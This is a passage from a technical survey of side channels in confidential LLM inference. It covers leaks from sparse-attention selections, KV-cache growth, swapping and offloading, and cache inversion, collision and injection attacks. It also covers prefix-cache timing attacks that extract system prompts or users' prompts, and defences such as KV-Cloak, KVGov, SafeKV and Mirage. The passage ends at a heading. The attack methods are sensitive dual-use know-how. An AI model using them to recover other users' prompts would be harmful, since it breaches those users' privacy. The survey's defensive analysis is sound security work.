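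I(t,s) = Σ w(t,j) · max(0, q(t,j)·k(s)), summed over the indexer's heads j.

The layer then reads the full cache entries of only the *k* tokens with the highest scores. *IndexCache* (2026) gives *k* as 2,048. The indexer itself reads all its short keys, so scoring leaks no more than dense attention does. The leak comes when the layer reads the full entries, because the text determines which ones it reads.

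*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 as other models that use this method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines it with two fixed patterns. Some layers compress the cache and select entries from it, while others compress it much further and read all of it. A small sliding window covers the latest tokens. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller version, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. Attention's reads depend on the text only in the 21 layers that select entries.

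The newer *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has a hierarchical indexer. If the indexer narrows the search in stages, as "hierarchical" suggests, its own reads may also depend on the text.

### How much a selection can reveal

Suppose a layer reads *k* of *B* blocks, and an observer sees exactly which ones. Let *X* be the text and *A* the selection. The information that *A* gives about *X*, written I(X; A), cannot exceed the entropy H(A), which is the average number of bits needed to record the selection. Entropy is highest when all possible selections are equally likely, so

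I(X; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ C(B, k),

where C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* blocks from *B*. There are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 blocks from 64, so one selection reveals at most about 32 bits.

That limit is weak because identifying one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 takes only 17 bits, and a model makes a new selection in many layers for every token it generates. In V4-Flash, each compressed entry stands for four tokens (*StreamIndex*, 2026), so a conversation of 131,072 tokens has 32,768 entries. Choosing 512 of them could reveal up to about 3,800 bits per layer.

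The real figure is much lower, partly because selections are correlated. *Multi-layer Indexer* reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets. If an observer knows that the second layer repeats seven of the first layer's eight blocks, the second layer's selection has only C(8,7) × 56 = 448 possibilities, or about 9 bits. A layer that reuses an earlier layer's selection unchanged, as *IndexCache* proposes, reveals nothing new. Some blocks may also be useful for almost every text, so an observer learns little from seeing the model select them. All the selections together also cannot reveal more about a conversation than the conversation contains.

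Coarser observation reduces the information further. If four blocks share each memory page, the observer sees only which of 16 pages the layer reads. Eight selected blocks can occupy two to eight pages, so there are 39,186 possible observations, or about 15 bits.

The limit rises by log₂(8!), or about 15 bits, if the observer can also see the order in which the layer reads the eight blocks and that order depends on their scores. Skip Softmax can also raise the limit because it has no fixed *k*. Any block after the first may be skipped or kept, so 64 blocks allow up to 63 bits.

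| What the observer sees | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| 8 of 64 blocks | 32 bits |
| The same, with the order of reads | 47 bits |
| The same without the order, with four blocks per page | 15 bits |
| A second layer known to repeat 7 of the first layer's 8 blocks | 9 bits |
| Blocks skipped by Skip Softmax, out of 64 | 63 bits |
| 512 of 32,768 entries | About 3,800 bits |

If the cache has no more than *k* entries, the layer selects all of them, so the selection reveals nothing as long as the layer reads them in a fixed order. For both DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Flash, this applies to conversations of up to about 2,048 tokens.

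### Recovering text from selections

In *SparLeak*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) recovered text from the selections made by sparse attention on a GPU outside any TEE. This appears to be the only published experiment of its kind. The attacker's program ran without special privileges on the same NVIDIA L20 as the victim's model. Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three kinds of selection, including block scoring.

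The attack relies on a system prompt, the standing instructions that a service puts before each user's question. The attacker knows these instructions but not the question, and watches which parts of the instructions the model reads. In one example, two questions differed only in the illness they mentioned, obesity or asthma, and the model's attention concentrated on different parts of the same instructions.

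During prefill, the spy program measured how much of its own data the victim displaced from the GPU's second-level cache to estimate how often the model read each page of keys and values. During decode, the spy timed its own address translations to find which pages the model had read at each step. A classifier trained on other questions and answers then used these patterns to guess the answer's tokens and attributes such as the illness or company in a question. On average, the attack correctly identified 90.9% of the attributes and 87.3% of the tokens.

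The token figure is less impressive than it sounds because the classifier chose from a fixed list of candidate tokens, which Chen and colleagues compiled from earlier answers to the same kind of question. It could never recover a name or number missing from that list. Language models also generated the templates for the medical questions, and real users would phrase their questions less uniformly. The evidence that selections reveal a question's subject is stronger. With Llama 3 8B and block scoring, the attack picked the right illness out of 60 in 88.4% of cases.

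Coarse pages gave only limited protection. A GPU page holds 64 kilobytes to 2 megabytes, enough for several tokens, so the attack first estimated which tokens within each page the model had used. This estimate can't add information about the victim's text, but it made classification easier, raising accuracy on illnesses from 74.4% to 98.7% for Llama 3 8B with a learned selector. When Chen and colleagues instead trained classifiers directly on recorded page traces, average accuracy was almost the same as for the full attack, so the traces must already have contained most of the useful information.

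Learned selectors leaked the most. The attack inferred attributes from them with an average accuracy of about 95.5%, compared with 86.4% for methods based on the model's activations. DeepSeek's indexer is also a learned selector, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it. Adding random choices was a poor defence. Replacing 30% of the selected tokens at random cut the attack's overall success on Llama 3 8B from 90.1% to 72.7%, but it also cut the model's ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 0.48 to 0.16.

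The attack doesn't carry over directly to a confidential GPU, which other customers' programs usually can't share. A model that runs on the CPU inside a TEE is probably more exposed. The host can trace accesses to 4,096-byte pages there, and in a model the size of Llama 2 7B, one token's keys in one layer fill two such pages if the software stores all the heads together. The host could then see which individual tokens are selected, without having to estimate them from larger pages. Jo and colleagues used page tracing under TDX to detect skipped feed-forward weights, but nobody appears to have tried it with attention. A confidential GPU could lose its advantage if the server keeps the cache in CPU memory and handles the selected entries there, as *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) does for DeepSeek-V4.

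## How the KV cache grows, moves and is offloaded

The KV cache grows with every token, and a busy server can run out of GPU memory for it. Many servers then move part of the cache to ordinary memory or to disk. The host may be able to measure this growth, and can observe at least some of the moves. If the cache leaves the TEE unencrypted, the host can reconstruct the conversation from it.

### Size per token

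Each layer stores a key and a value for every token. Many models save space by letting several attention heads share them, so the size depends on the number of separate key-value (KV) heads:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 KV heads, each with a dimension of 128. At 16 bits per value, each token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, in the KV cache. A conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights.

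An observer needs to know the model and the precision of its KV cache to convert a size in bytes into a number of tokens. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), on isolating users' data in a shared server, gives 400 KB per token for OPT-13B. The formula gives 800 KiB at 16 bits, so the lower figure would be consistent with 8-bit values.

### Blocks and allocation

Serving programs such as vLLM divide the cache into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and keep a table of each conversation's blocks. The blocks don't have to be next to each other in memory, so the server can add one whenever a conversation needs more space. For Llama 3.1 8B, a block takes up 2 MiB across all layers.

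Suppose a server runs on the CPU in a TDX guest and requests memory for each 16-token block only when it needs it. A user sends a 100-token prompt and gets a 300-token answer. Prefill needs seven blocks at once, so the host can infer that the prompt has between 97 and 112 tokens. The seventh block has room for 12 more tokens, so the 13th decode pass needs a new block, as does every 16th pass after that. If the host can count the passes before the first new block, it can subtract those 12 from 112 to get the exact prompt length. By the end, the cache holds 399 tokens in 25 blocks, because the model never processes the last token of its answer.

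Nobody appears to have measured conversation lengths this way, and the method would work less well over time because the guest normally keeps a page after first using it. A later conversation that fits in memory the guest already has would cause no new allocations.

A server can hide the allocations completely by reserving a pool for the whole cache at startup. It also has to write to every page of the pool then, because an operating system may not supply physical memory until a page is first used. The pool doesn't hide accesses, though. Dense attention reads every earlier block in each decode pass, so a host that has found the pool could trace one page per block and count the blocks in use. If the pool is in a confidential GPU's memory, the host can't observe the allocations or the accesses.

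The way the KV cache grows, moves and is offloaded reveals lengths but not wording, provided the server assigns blocks only by length and arrival time. It also depends on the wording if the server reuses blocks from an earlier prompt with the same opening, or if speculative decoding removes the cache entries of rejected draft tokens.

### Eviction and swapping

A server that runs short of memory can delete some of a conversation's KV cache entries. H2O, a method from 2023, keeps the entries for recent tokens and for those that have received the most attention, so the text affects which entries are deleted. On a CPU, the host might be able to tell which old entries the server overwrites, and therefore which tokens received less attention. This is an inference from how H2O works and would need to be demonstrated.

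The server can also pause a whole request, copy its cache to CPU memory, and copy it back later. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes two common orders for swapping. When a server swaps whole requests, it usually removes the one with the lowest priority first and brings it back last. Other servers swap the caches of all requests one layer at a time and bring the layers back in the same order. Neither order depends on what the user wrote.

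What the host can learn from a swap depends mainly on whether the cache leaves the TEE in plaintext, leaves it encrypted, or stays inside.

### Plaintext outside the TEE

*Shadow in the Cache* tests how much of a prompt an attacker can recover from an unencrypted cache. The attacker is the company that runs the service and has both the cache and the model's weights. The experiments didn't involve a TEE. They used 1,000 samples of real chatbot conversations and seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

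The simplest attack, inversion, reverses the calculation that produced the cache. A value vector is *v* = *x*·*W*, where *x* is the layer's input for one token and *W* is a weight matrix. If *W* is square and invertible, the attacker can compute *x* = *v*·*W*⁻¹. In the first layer, *x* identifies the token. Inversion worked almost perfectly on the original LLaMA-7B. It failed on Llama 3.1 8B, where the shared KV heads reduce 4,096 numbers to 1,024, so many inputs give the same output. But it succeeded on Llama 3.2 1B, which also shares its KV heads, so sharing isn't a reliable protection.

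The collision attack guesses tokens in order. Once the attacker knows the first few, it runs its own copy of the model with different candidates for the next token and compares the resulting keys with the stolen key. The right token gives a much closer match than the others. The attacker tries candidates in batches of 256, starting with the most likely, and stops when one candidate's key is closer to the stolen key than the batch average by more than three standard deviations. On Llama 3.2 1B, searching only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary preserved 96.1% of the attack's accuracy and cut the time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds.

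A wrong guess also spoils the guesses after it, so the stopping rule matters. If the right token is the *r*-th candidate, the probability of finding it is

P(success) = P(a wrong token is rejected)^(r−1) × P(the right token is accepted).

With *r* = 64, the rule of three standard deviations recovers 91.84% of tokens. At that rate, the attacker would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 18% of the time. An attacker who can also send prompts and inspect the resulting cache can calibrate the rule. Calibration raised recovery to nearly 100% when the attacker had the exact weights.

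The injection attack loads the stolen cache into the attacker's copy of the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". It is quick but less accurate than the collision attack, and it needs the cache of every layer, whereas the collision attack needs only one.

The table gives BERTScores, which measure similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores are rounded to two decimal places. Where the table lists three numbers, they are for the first, middle and last layers.

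| Model | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Calibrated collision | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.45, 0.77, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.88, 0.79, 0.89 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.78, 0.67, 0.82 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.87, 0.65, 0.76 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.23 | 0.92, 0.55, 0.78 | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.42 |
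| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, attacked with the base model's weights | 0.08 | 0.64, 0.49, 0.64 | 0.89, 0.26, 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B, attacked with LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.07 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.09 |

A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the new weights secret gets little protection, because an attacker with the base model can still recover most of a prompt from the first layer. The attacks fail only if the attacker's weights come from an unrelated model.

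*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes KV-Shield, an earlier defence that stores a shuffled cache on an untrusted GPU and keeps the order secret inside the TEE. According to *Shadow in the Cache*, the defence is too weak because the order never changes and shuffling preserves the statistical distribution of the cached values.

The same paper proposes a replacement called KV-Cloak. Before a block leaves the TEE, KV-Cloak transforms each head's keys *K* (one row per token) into

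K′ = S·P·(K + A)·M

and treats the values in the same way. *S* and *M* are secret matrices, *A* is a secret mask, and *P* puts the rows in a new random order each time. The mask contains unusually large numbers that let the server work out the order later without storing it. Without *P*, an attacker who could choose prompts would be able to solve for *S* and *M* by comparing the results. On the three models for which the main results compare the defences, no attack on the protected cache scored above 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 66.8%.

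KV-Cloak's speed advantage over ordinary encryption is probably smaller than the roughly 200-fold difference reported in its paper. KV-Cloak took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte and AES encryption took 3,021, but both ran as unoptimised code. Asad and Grunseid measured about 100 milliseconds per gigabyte for large encrypted transfers to a GPU. By that standard, KV-Cloak is about six times as fast as AES.

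KV-Cloak also gives a weaker guarantee. The paper argues that an attacker couldn't find the secret matrices by brute force because there are too many ways to order a block's rows. A block of 16 tokens has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders. For that size, the paper's formula for the total work gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, ignoring constant factors, which a large computing cluster could manage. Blocks of 32 tokens would make brute force infeasible. KV-Cloak doesn't hide how many blocks the server moves, or when, at any block size.

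### Ciphertext outside the TEE

A server with a confidential GPU swaps its cache through the encrypted bounce buffer. The CPU decrypts the data into private memory and encrypts it again when the request resumes. On an H100, Tan and colleagues measured only 5.83 GB/s for large encrypted copies to the GPU, compared with 55.31 GB/s without confidential mode. They also ran vLLM with OPT-30B, whose weights fill three quarters of the GPU's memory, so the server often had to swap. Confidential mode reduced performance by 33.3 to 52.8%.

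PipeLLM encrypts data before the GPU requests it. It must predict both the data and the order of transfers, because the channel's message counter is part of the encryption. PipeLLM predicts the next swap from the pattern of earlier ones and leaves some counter values free for other traffic. If those values go unused, it sends one-byte dummy messages to move the counter forward. PipeLLM reduced the loss to between 5.2% and 14.2%. It keeps the encrypted data in private memory until it has confirmed the prediction, so the host never receives the ciphertext of a wrong guess.

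Encryption doesn't hide the size of a swap. PipeLLM recognises swaps by their size, since they usually exceed 128 KB while most other transfers are below 8 KB, and the host could do the same. If a server running Llama 3.1 8B swaps out 40 MiB for one request, the host can infer that the request has 20 blocks, and therefore between 305 and 320 tokens. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that the driver split traffic from the GPU into pieces of about 517 KB, so the host would see about 81 pieces and could add up their sizes. An observer who knew only that the swap took about 4 milliseconds could still make a reasonable estimate. No published attack appears to have tried this.

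The timing shows when the server ran short of memory and how long it paused a request. This may reveal how busy the service is, but it reveals little about any one prompt. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that PipeLLM's dummy messages also reveal that the server is swapping and how often PipeLLM's predictions fail, but they leave open whether an attacker could use this. For the swapping orders they describe, a failed prediction should reflect scheduling rather than text.

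The host may also be able to tell which blocks the server brings back. The message counter stops the host from recognising a block by its ciphertext. But the CPU has to read the block from private memory before encrypting it, so a host that traces page accesses could see where the block was stored. This would matter most if the server retrieved only the blocks relevant to the current query, because the choice of blocks would then depend on the text.

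A server could store a block's ciphertext and reuse it instead of encrypting the block again. Tan and colleagues warn that the host could then recognise repeated data and might be able to get the GPU to accept an old message.

Saving the cache to an encrypted disk creates a similar problem, because the host can log every storage access, as *Opal* (2026) points out in its design for a private AI memory. If a service saves a conversation's cache and loads it when the user returns a week later, the host could link the two visits by matching the disk sectors, even if it didn't know who the user was. This follows from the design rather than from an experiment on a language model.

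### A cache that stays inside

The host learns least if the cache never leaves the memory of a confidential GPU, where nobody has shown that the host can observe which parts of the cache the model reads. *CloakLM* (2026) describes this memory as access-controlled but unencrypted, which supports Yin and Wang's account of a firewall around it.

CPU memory inside the TEE protects the cache's contents equally well but exposes accesses to that memory. *Here is a GIFT* keeps swapped blocks in protected CPU memory to avoid encrypting them, because it mainly addresses untrusted serving software. In a TDX or SEV-SNP guest, the host could still trace the pages of such a swap area and count the blocks in it.

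As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have recovered text from a dense model's cache reads alone, inside or outside a TEE. This is expected in theory, since the reads depend only on length. Chen and colleagues recovered text from a sparse model's reads, but on an ordinary GPU and with a fixed list of candidate tokens. Jo and colleagues attacked a server under TDX that used a KV cache, but their signal came from the feed-forward weights. The near-perfect results in *Shadow in the Cache* required access to the cache's contents.

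### Splitting attention between two processes

An ordinary confidential service protects the prompt from the cloud company but not from the company that provides the model. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) proposes Petridish, a system that protects it from both. Petridish runs in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. Each user has a separate process that performs prefill and keeps the prompt's KV cache. A process run by the model provider generates all users' answers together and keeps the KV cache for those answers.

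The two processes divide the attention calculation between them. At each layer, the provider's process sends the current token's query *q* to the user's process. The user's process applies attention to the prompt and returns the result, A(in). The provider's process computes A(out) from the answer so far and combines the two:

output = (γ(in)·A(in) + γ(out)·A(out)) / (γ(in) + γ(out)),

where γ(in) and γ(out) are the sums of the exponentials in each softmax. The output is the same as for ordinary attention, and the provider's process never receives the prompt or its keys and values. It does see the whole answer, which may repeat parts of the prompt.

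Li and colleagues argue that A(in) is "typically irreversible" because attention discards much of the original information. They measured Petridish's speed but didn't test this claim. In the experiments they cite, researchers tried to reconstruct prompts from answers without using the values of A(in).

Their argument is less convincing because the provider receives many such values, not just one. With Llama 3 8B, it receives 32 × 32 × 128 = 131,072 numbers for each token the model generates: 128 for each of the 32 attention heads in each of the 32 layers. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, prompts and answers had 64 tokens each, which gives about 8.3 million numbers per request. A 64-token prompt contains at most about 1,100 bits of information. Many of the numbers are surely redundant, but there are easily enough to identify the prompt.

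The provider also needs γ(in) to combine the results, though Li and colleagues leave it out of their list of what the provider learns. They subtract the highest score before taking exponentials, for numerical stability, so the largest attention weight on any prompt token is 1/γ(in). If the user's process sends γ(in) unchanged, the provider can infer from a value near 1 that A(in) is almost entirely the value vector of a single token. In the first layer of a Llama model, that vector depends only on the token, so the provider could look it up in a list computed from the model's weights. Someone would have to measure how often a head concentrates on one informative token.

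The provider could also test guesses at the prompt. It has the model's weights, so it can run prefill on a guessed prompt, apply the queries it has already sent, and compare the results with the A(in) it received. A(in) mixes the whole prompt, so the provider must guess all of it at once, rather than one token at a time as in the collision attack. That would be hard for a long, unfamiliar prompt. But if the provider knows everything except which of 60 illnesses a form mentions, it needs at most 60 guesses. The provider doesn't have to tamper with the answer, so the attack fits Li and colleagues' threat model, in which the provider follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can.

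A result from a related setting also weakens the argument that complex transformations hide the text. *LLMs in Cloud* reports an attack that recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3, with a token-matching F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. The attack used the model's intermediate results for the prompt, and Petridish keeps those in the user's process, so the attack doesn't break Petridish directly. Li and colleagues' claim is probably false for prompts the provider can largely guess, and it remains untested for prompts the provider knows nothing about.

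## KV caches shared between users

A KV cache that never leaves the TEE can still expose a prompt if the server reuses one customer's entries for another. Many servers do this, a technique called prefix caching, because prompts often begin with the same instructions or documents. Reusing entries makes replies start sooner, so a customer who times replies may be able to find out what others have recently sent.

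### Why a matching prompt gets a faster reply

Suppose a clinic sends the prompt "Write a referral letter for Anna Berg, who has asthma". The server keeps the prompt's keys and values after it has answered. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a second customer's prompt also begins "Write a referral letter for Anna Berg", the keys and values for those words would be the same, so the server reuses the stored ones and runs prefill only on the rest. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, even if the prompts match again later.

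The serving program SGLang stores openings in a tree and can match any number of tokens. vLLM reuses only complete 16-token blocks. It labels block *j* with

h(j) = H(h(j−1), tokens of block j),

where *H* is a hash function. Each label depends on the whole prompt up to that point, so a matching label means that everything before it matched too.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time saved by reusing a cached token. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to process each prompt token, which takes an A100 GPU at least 0.045 milliseconds. Loading the token's stored key and value takes about 0.00035 milliseconds. The saving per token is tiny, but it adds up over a long opening. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the time to the first token for a prompt with a 2,119-token opening as 149.6 milliseconds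 when the server had to process the opening and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was already in the cache.

### Why a TEE does not stop the attack

Memory encryption does not stop an ordinary customer from sending a guess, requesting a one-token answer, and timing the reply. If the guess matches, the server reuses the victim's cache entries inside the TEE. Remote attestation still succeeds because the server is working as its developers intended.

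A malicious host with an account could measure response times with less noise than other customers, because it avoids network delays and can hold back other traffic. The published attacks all ran on ordinary servers or commercial services, and nobody appears to have repeated them inside a TEE. However, the leak follows directly from sharing the cache, and confidential mode's extra delays are unlikely to hide a saving of 100 milliseconds.

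### Recovering a prompt token by token

Song and colleagues attacked a system prompt that the chatbot's developer wanted to keep secret. They ran SGLang with a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a server with two A100s, and the attacker connected over a local network.

To test a guess for the next token, the attacker sends the known part of the prompt followed by the guess. At about the same time, it sends the known part followed by a rare token that is almost certainly wrong, and compares the two response times. With one comparison per guess, Song and colleagues recognised 88% of hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. With ten, they recognised 99% of hits and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits.

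They then tried to recover 200 system prompts from a collection of more than 350,000. The attacker used the rest of the collection to train a language model that suggested likely next tokens. Each recovered token took 5.57 guesses and 111.46 requests on average, and the reported recovery accuracy was 89.0%. The attacker gave up on a token after 80 wrong guesses, and even the more successful half of the attempts recovered only 11.58 tokens on average, so the 89.0% is not the share of each prompt that was recovered. The longest recovered passage had 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests.

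Each guess the attacker sends also enters the cache, so sending it again gets a fast reply whether the guess was right or wrong. The attacker could still repeat its measurements by resetting the cache. Fifteen unrelated requests pushed out the old entries in about five seconds, and using the chatbot again put the system prompt back. This doesn't work for a prompt that another customer sends only once, because the attacker can't put that prompt back.

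*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies instead of their timing. When requests are waiting, SGLang can serve those with the longest cached opening first. Suppose the attacker knows that a victim's prompt begins "Imagine you are" and wants the next token. The attacker sends many copies of a dummy request, "Imagine you are %", then requests ending in "a", "an" and "the", then more dummies. The first dummies to be processed add their text to the cache, so the waiting dummies all match four cached tokens. Wrong guesses match only three and are answered last. If the victim wrote "an", that guess also matches four, so its reply arrives between those of the two groups of dummies.

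Wu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 13B on one A100, in a simulated service with many users. The attack succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, and 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the template around it. The rate was 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input, but this figure includes partial recoveries. With a known template, finding a user's gender, age, weight and height took 60 requests in total. Without such help, the attack takes 148 to 306 requests per token, according to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

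Serving requests in order of arrival would remove PromptPeek's signal, but matching requests would still finish sooner.

### Confirming a guess

An attacker who already suspects what the victim sent has a much easier task. Song and colleagues built an application that summarised documents using DeepSeek's commercial service. All the application's users shared the developer's account, and therefore its cache. The attacker tried to determine which of 200 documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, another user had submitted. A single request per document, with a cut-off of two seconds, gave an average accuracy of 89% and a false-positive rate of 0.05. An investment firm that submitted a document about a company could reveal its interest in that company this way, even if the document was public.

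Forms and templates are vulnerable for a similar reason. InputSnatch, a 2024 attack by Zheng and colleagues, fills in the unknown fields of a known template. According to Addagada, it recovered the disease in 62% of cases and the description of symptoms in 13.5%.

Matching only whole blocks makes unknown text much harder to recover, because the attacker has to guess 16 tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possibilities. But if the only unknown is an eight-digit account number in a fixed sentence, there are just 10⁸, and checking one particular number takes a single request. Addagada concludes that block size gives no protection against such checks. This holds only if the attacker knows all the other tokens in the block, so a user's free text right after the account number would still hinder the check.

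Some services also have a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns them for questions with a similar meaning, so an attacker doesn't need the exact wording of a user's question. In a test with GPTCache, Song and colleagues identified 81.4% of requests that linked a particular name to a particular illness with one probing request each, and 95.4% with five.

### Which services shared their caches

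Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. (This Stanford group is not the one that examined NVIDIA's driver.) One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. The researchers compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for new random prompts. They counted a provider as caching only if a difference that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising by accident.

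The audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this applied to an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. A table by Song and colleagues from August 2024 lists Claude and DeepSeek among services that share caches. Their test, as described, repeated identical requests without comparing separate customers, so the audit is better evidence of sharing between customers.

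After Gu and colleagues notified the providers, at least five made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between customers. A 2026 survey, *From Models to Services*, still relies on their audit to describe commercial practice. The best independent evidence is therefore two years old and doesn't establish any provider's policy in October 2026.

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts from these services, but failed because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Their audit worked when prompts matched over thousands of tokens, and its accuracy fell to chance as prompts became short. A remote attacker can realistically confirm that a long document is in the cache, but reading a stranger's prompt word by word has mostly been shown only in the laboratory.

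### When a busy server hides the signal

Other customers' requests add random delays. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the effect on a vLLM server that was also serving real users. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA GB10. The experiment timed pairs of requests, one before the test text entered the cache and one after.

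The cached request was faster in 69.5% of pairs when the experimenter added no traffic. This fell to 52.5%, close to chance, when extra requests were running for about 61% of the measurement time, and rose to 58.4% when the extra load was almost constant. A steady load may slow both requests in a pair, while an intermittent load often slows only one.

An attacker can take *k* pairs and go with the majority. If each pair is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *k* is odd, the majority is right with probability

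P(k) = Σ C(k,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(k−i), summed over i = (k+1)/2 … k.

With nine pairs, the attacker is right 89.5% of the time without the extra traffic, 69.9% at the highest load and 56.2% at the load that is worst for the attacker. By the same formula, the attacker needs about 15 pairs to be right 95% of the time without the extra traffic, and about 1,080 at the worst load.

Averaging can therefore overcome the noise if the attacker gets enough independent measurements. An attacker can do this for a system prompt, which is cached again whenever someone uses the chatbot. A prompt that a customer sends once usually doesn't allow it, because the attacker's first guess spoils the measurement of the second. The noise on a busy server can protect such a prompt well, especially if the attacker needs to learn only a few tokens. It protects long documents less well, since a cache hit saves far more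 time than the noise adds.

The protection also disappears when traffic drops, and an attacker can wait for a quiet hour, so Abu Bakar warns operators not to treat contention as a defence. His results for SGLang, the program used in both token-by-token attacks, were inconclusive.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to give every user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that separate caches lose much of that benefit. Both can be right, depending on how people use the service. Chu and colleagues found that in one collection of multi-turn chats, reuse within a user's own prompts was 31.47% and reuse between users was 9.45%. In a collection of prompts for common tasks, the figures were 0% and 63.10%.

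Addagada's KVGov separates users by adding a secret value, or salt, to the first block's hash. Each user has a different salt, so identical prompts from two users get different hashes and never match. vLLM already has a setting for this. To recover some speed, Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private part of the prompt begins, so that users can still share a common opening. His argument that this gives an attacker nothing useful holds only if the opening is public. A confidential system prompt, which Song and colleagues targeted, would remain exposed.

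SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, shares only text that appears harmless. Every new block starts as private. Pattern rules and a small language model then check it in the background, with a larger model for difficult cases, and SafeKV makes the block shareable if it passes. A monitor makes the block private again if its use looks like an attack. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) is another selective-sharing system. A detector can miss text that is sensitive only in context. It can easily recognise a card number, but nothing in a public company report shows that an investor's interest in it is secret.

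Mirage (Yan and Zhang, 2026) also monitors behaviour. An attacker guessing a secret has to try many continuations of the same opening, so Mirage counts new continuations of sensitive openings. Once an opening has too many, Mirage delays every reply that uses it until the reply looks like a cache miss. It delays the whole stream of tokens by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't reveal the delay. The GPU still avoids recomputing the opening. But the first few guesses get their normal timing, which may be enough for an attacker to check one account number.

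| Defence | What it hides from other customers | Guarantee | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | All matches between users | Complete for this channel, if the separation works | First token 2.3–8.9% later for Llama 2 13B and 8.3–38.9% later for Llama 2 70B (Chu and colleagues); about 45% later for a 14-billion-parameter model (Yan and Zhang) |
| KVGov | All matches between users, or only those in the private part | Cryptographic for exact matches; none for semantic caches | As for separate caches; salting only the private part keeps an estimated 92.8% of the benefit if 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are common |
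| SafeKV | Matches in text it classifies as sensitive | None for text it misclassifies | Up to 40.58% less delay to the first token than with separate caches |
| Mirage | Matches after repeated guessing | A bound on what timing reveals once delays begin; early guesses still leak | None for public openings; heavily probed ones are as slow as a miss |

Addagada tested KVGov's protection only in simulation, and his simulated version of PromptPeek compares response times, while the real attack uses the order of replies. The real attack should fail too, because it also depends on a match between different users' prompts.

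SafeKV and Mirage need extra care in a TEE. SafeKV's pattern rules scan the prompt, and if they run on the CPU, their memory accesses may depend on the text, which would give the host a new trace to observe. Mirage delays only the reply, so a host that watches transfers from a confidential GPU could see the first token arrive early, before the reply is sent. Both points follow from the designs. Yan and Zhang exclude privileged attackers from their threat model.

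### One TEE per user, or one for many

Giving each user a dedicated TEE, with its own copy of the serving software and its own cache, removes the attack completely because no other user's requests can reach the stored entries. This is very inefficient, since every TEE needs its own copy of the weights and the server can no longer batch different users' requests together. If the "user" is a company, its employees may still be able to learn about one another's prompts.

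Running the server in a TEE shared by many users doesn't remove the timing difference, but it can let customers verify how the server handles its cache. If the attested software and settings include a separate salt for every user, a provider can't turn sharing back on without changing the attestation. The software that identifies users must also run inside the TEE. Otherwise, a malicious host could label its own requests with a victim's identity and get the victim's salt.

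## Speculative decoding

Separate caches stop customers from learning about one another's prompts by timing cache hits. If the server uses speculative decoding, an eavesdropper on the network may still learn something from how an answer arrives, because the server generates predictable passages faster than unpredictable ones. To interpret these patterns, the eavesdropper usually has to send its own prompts to the same service first and record how the answers arrive.

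### The algorithm

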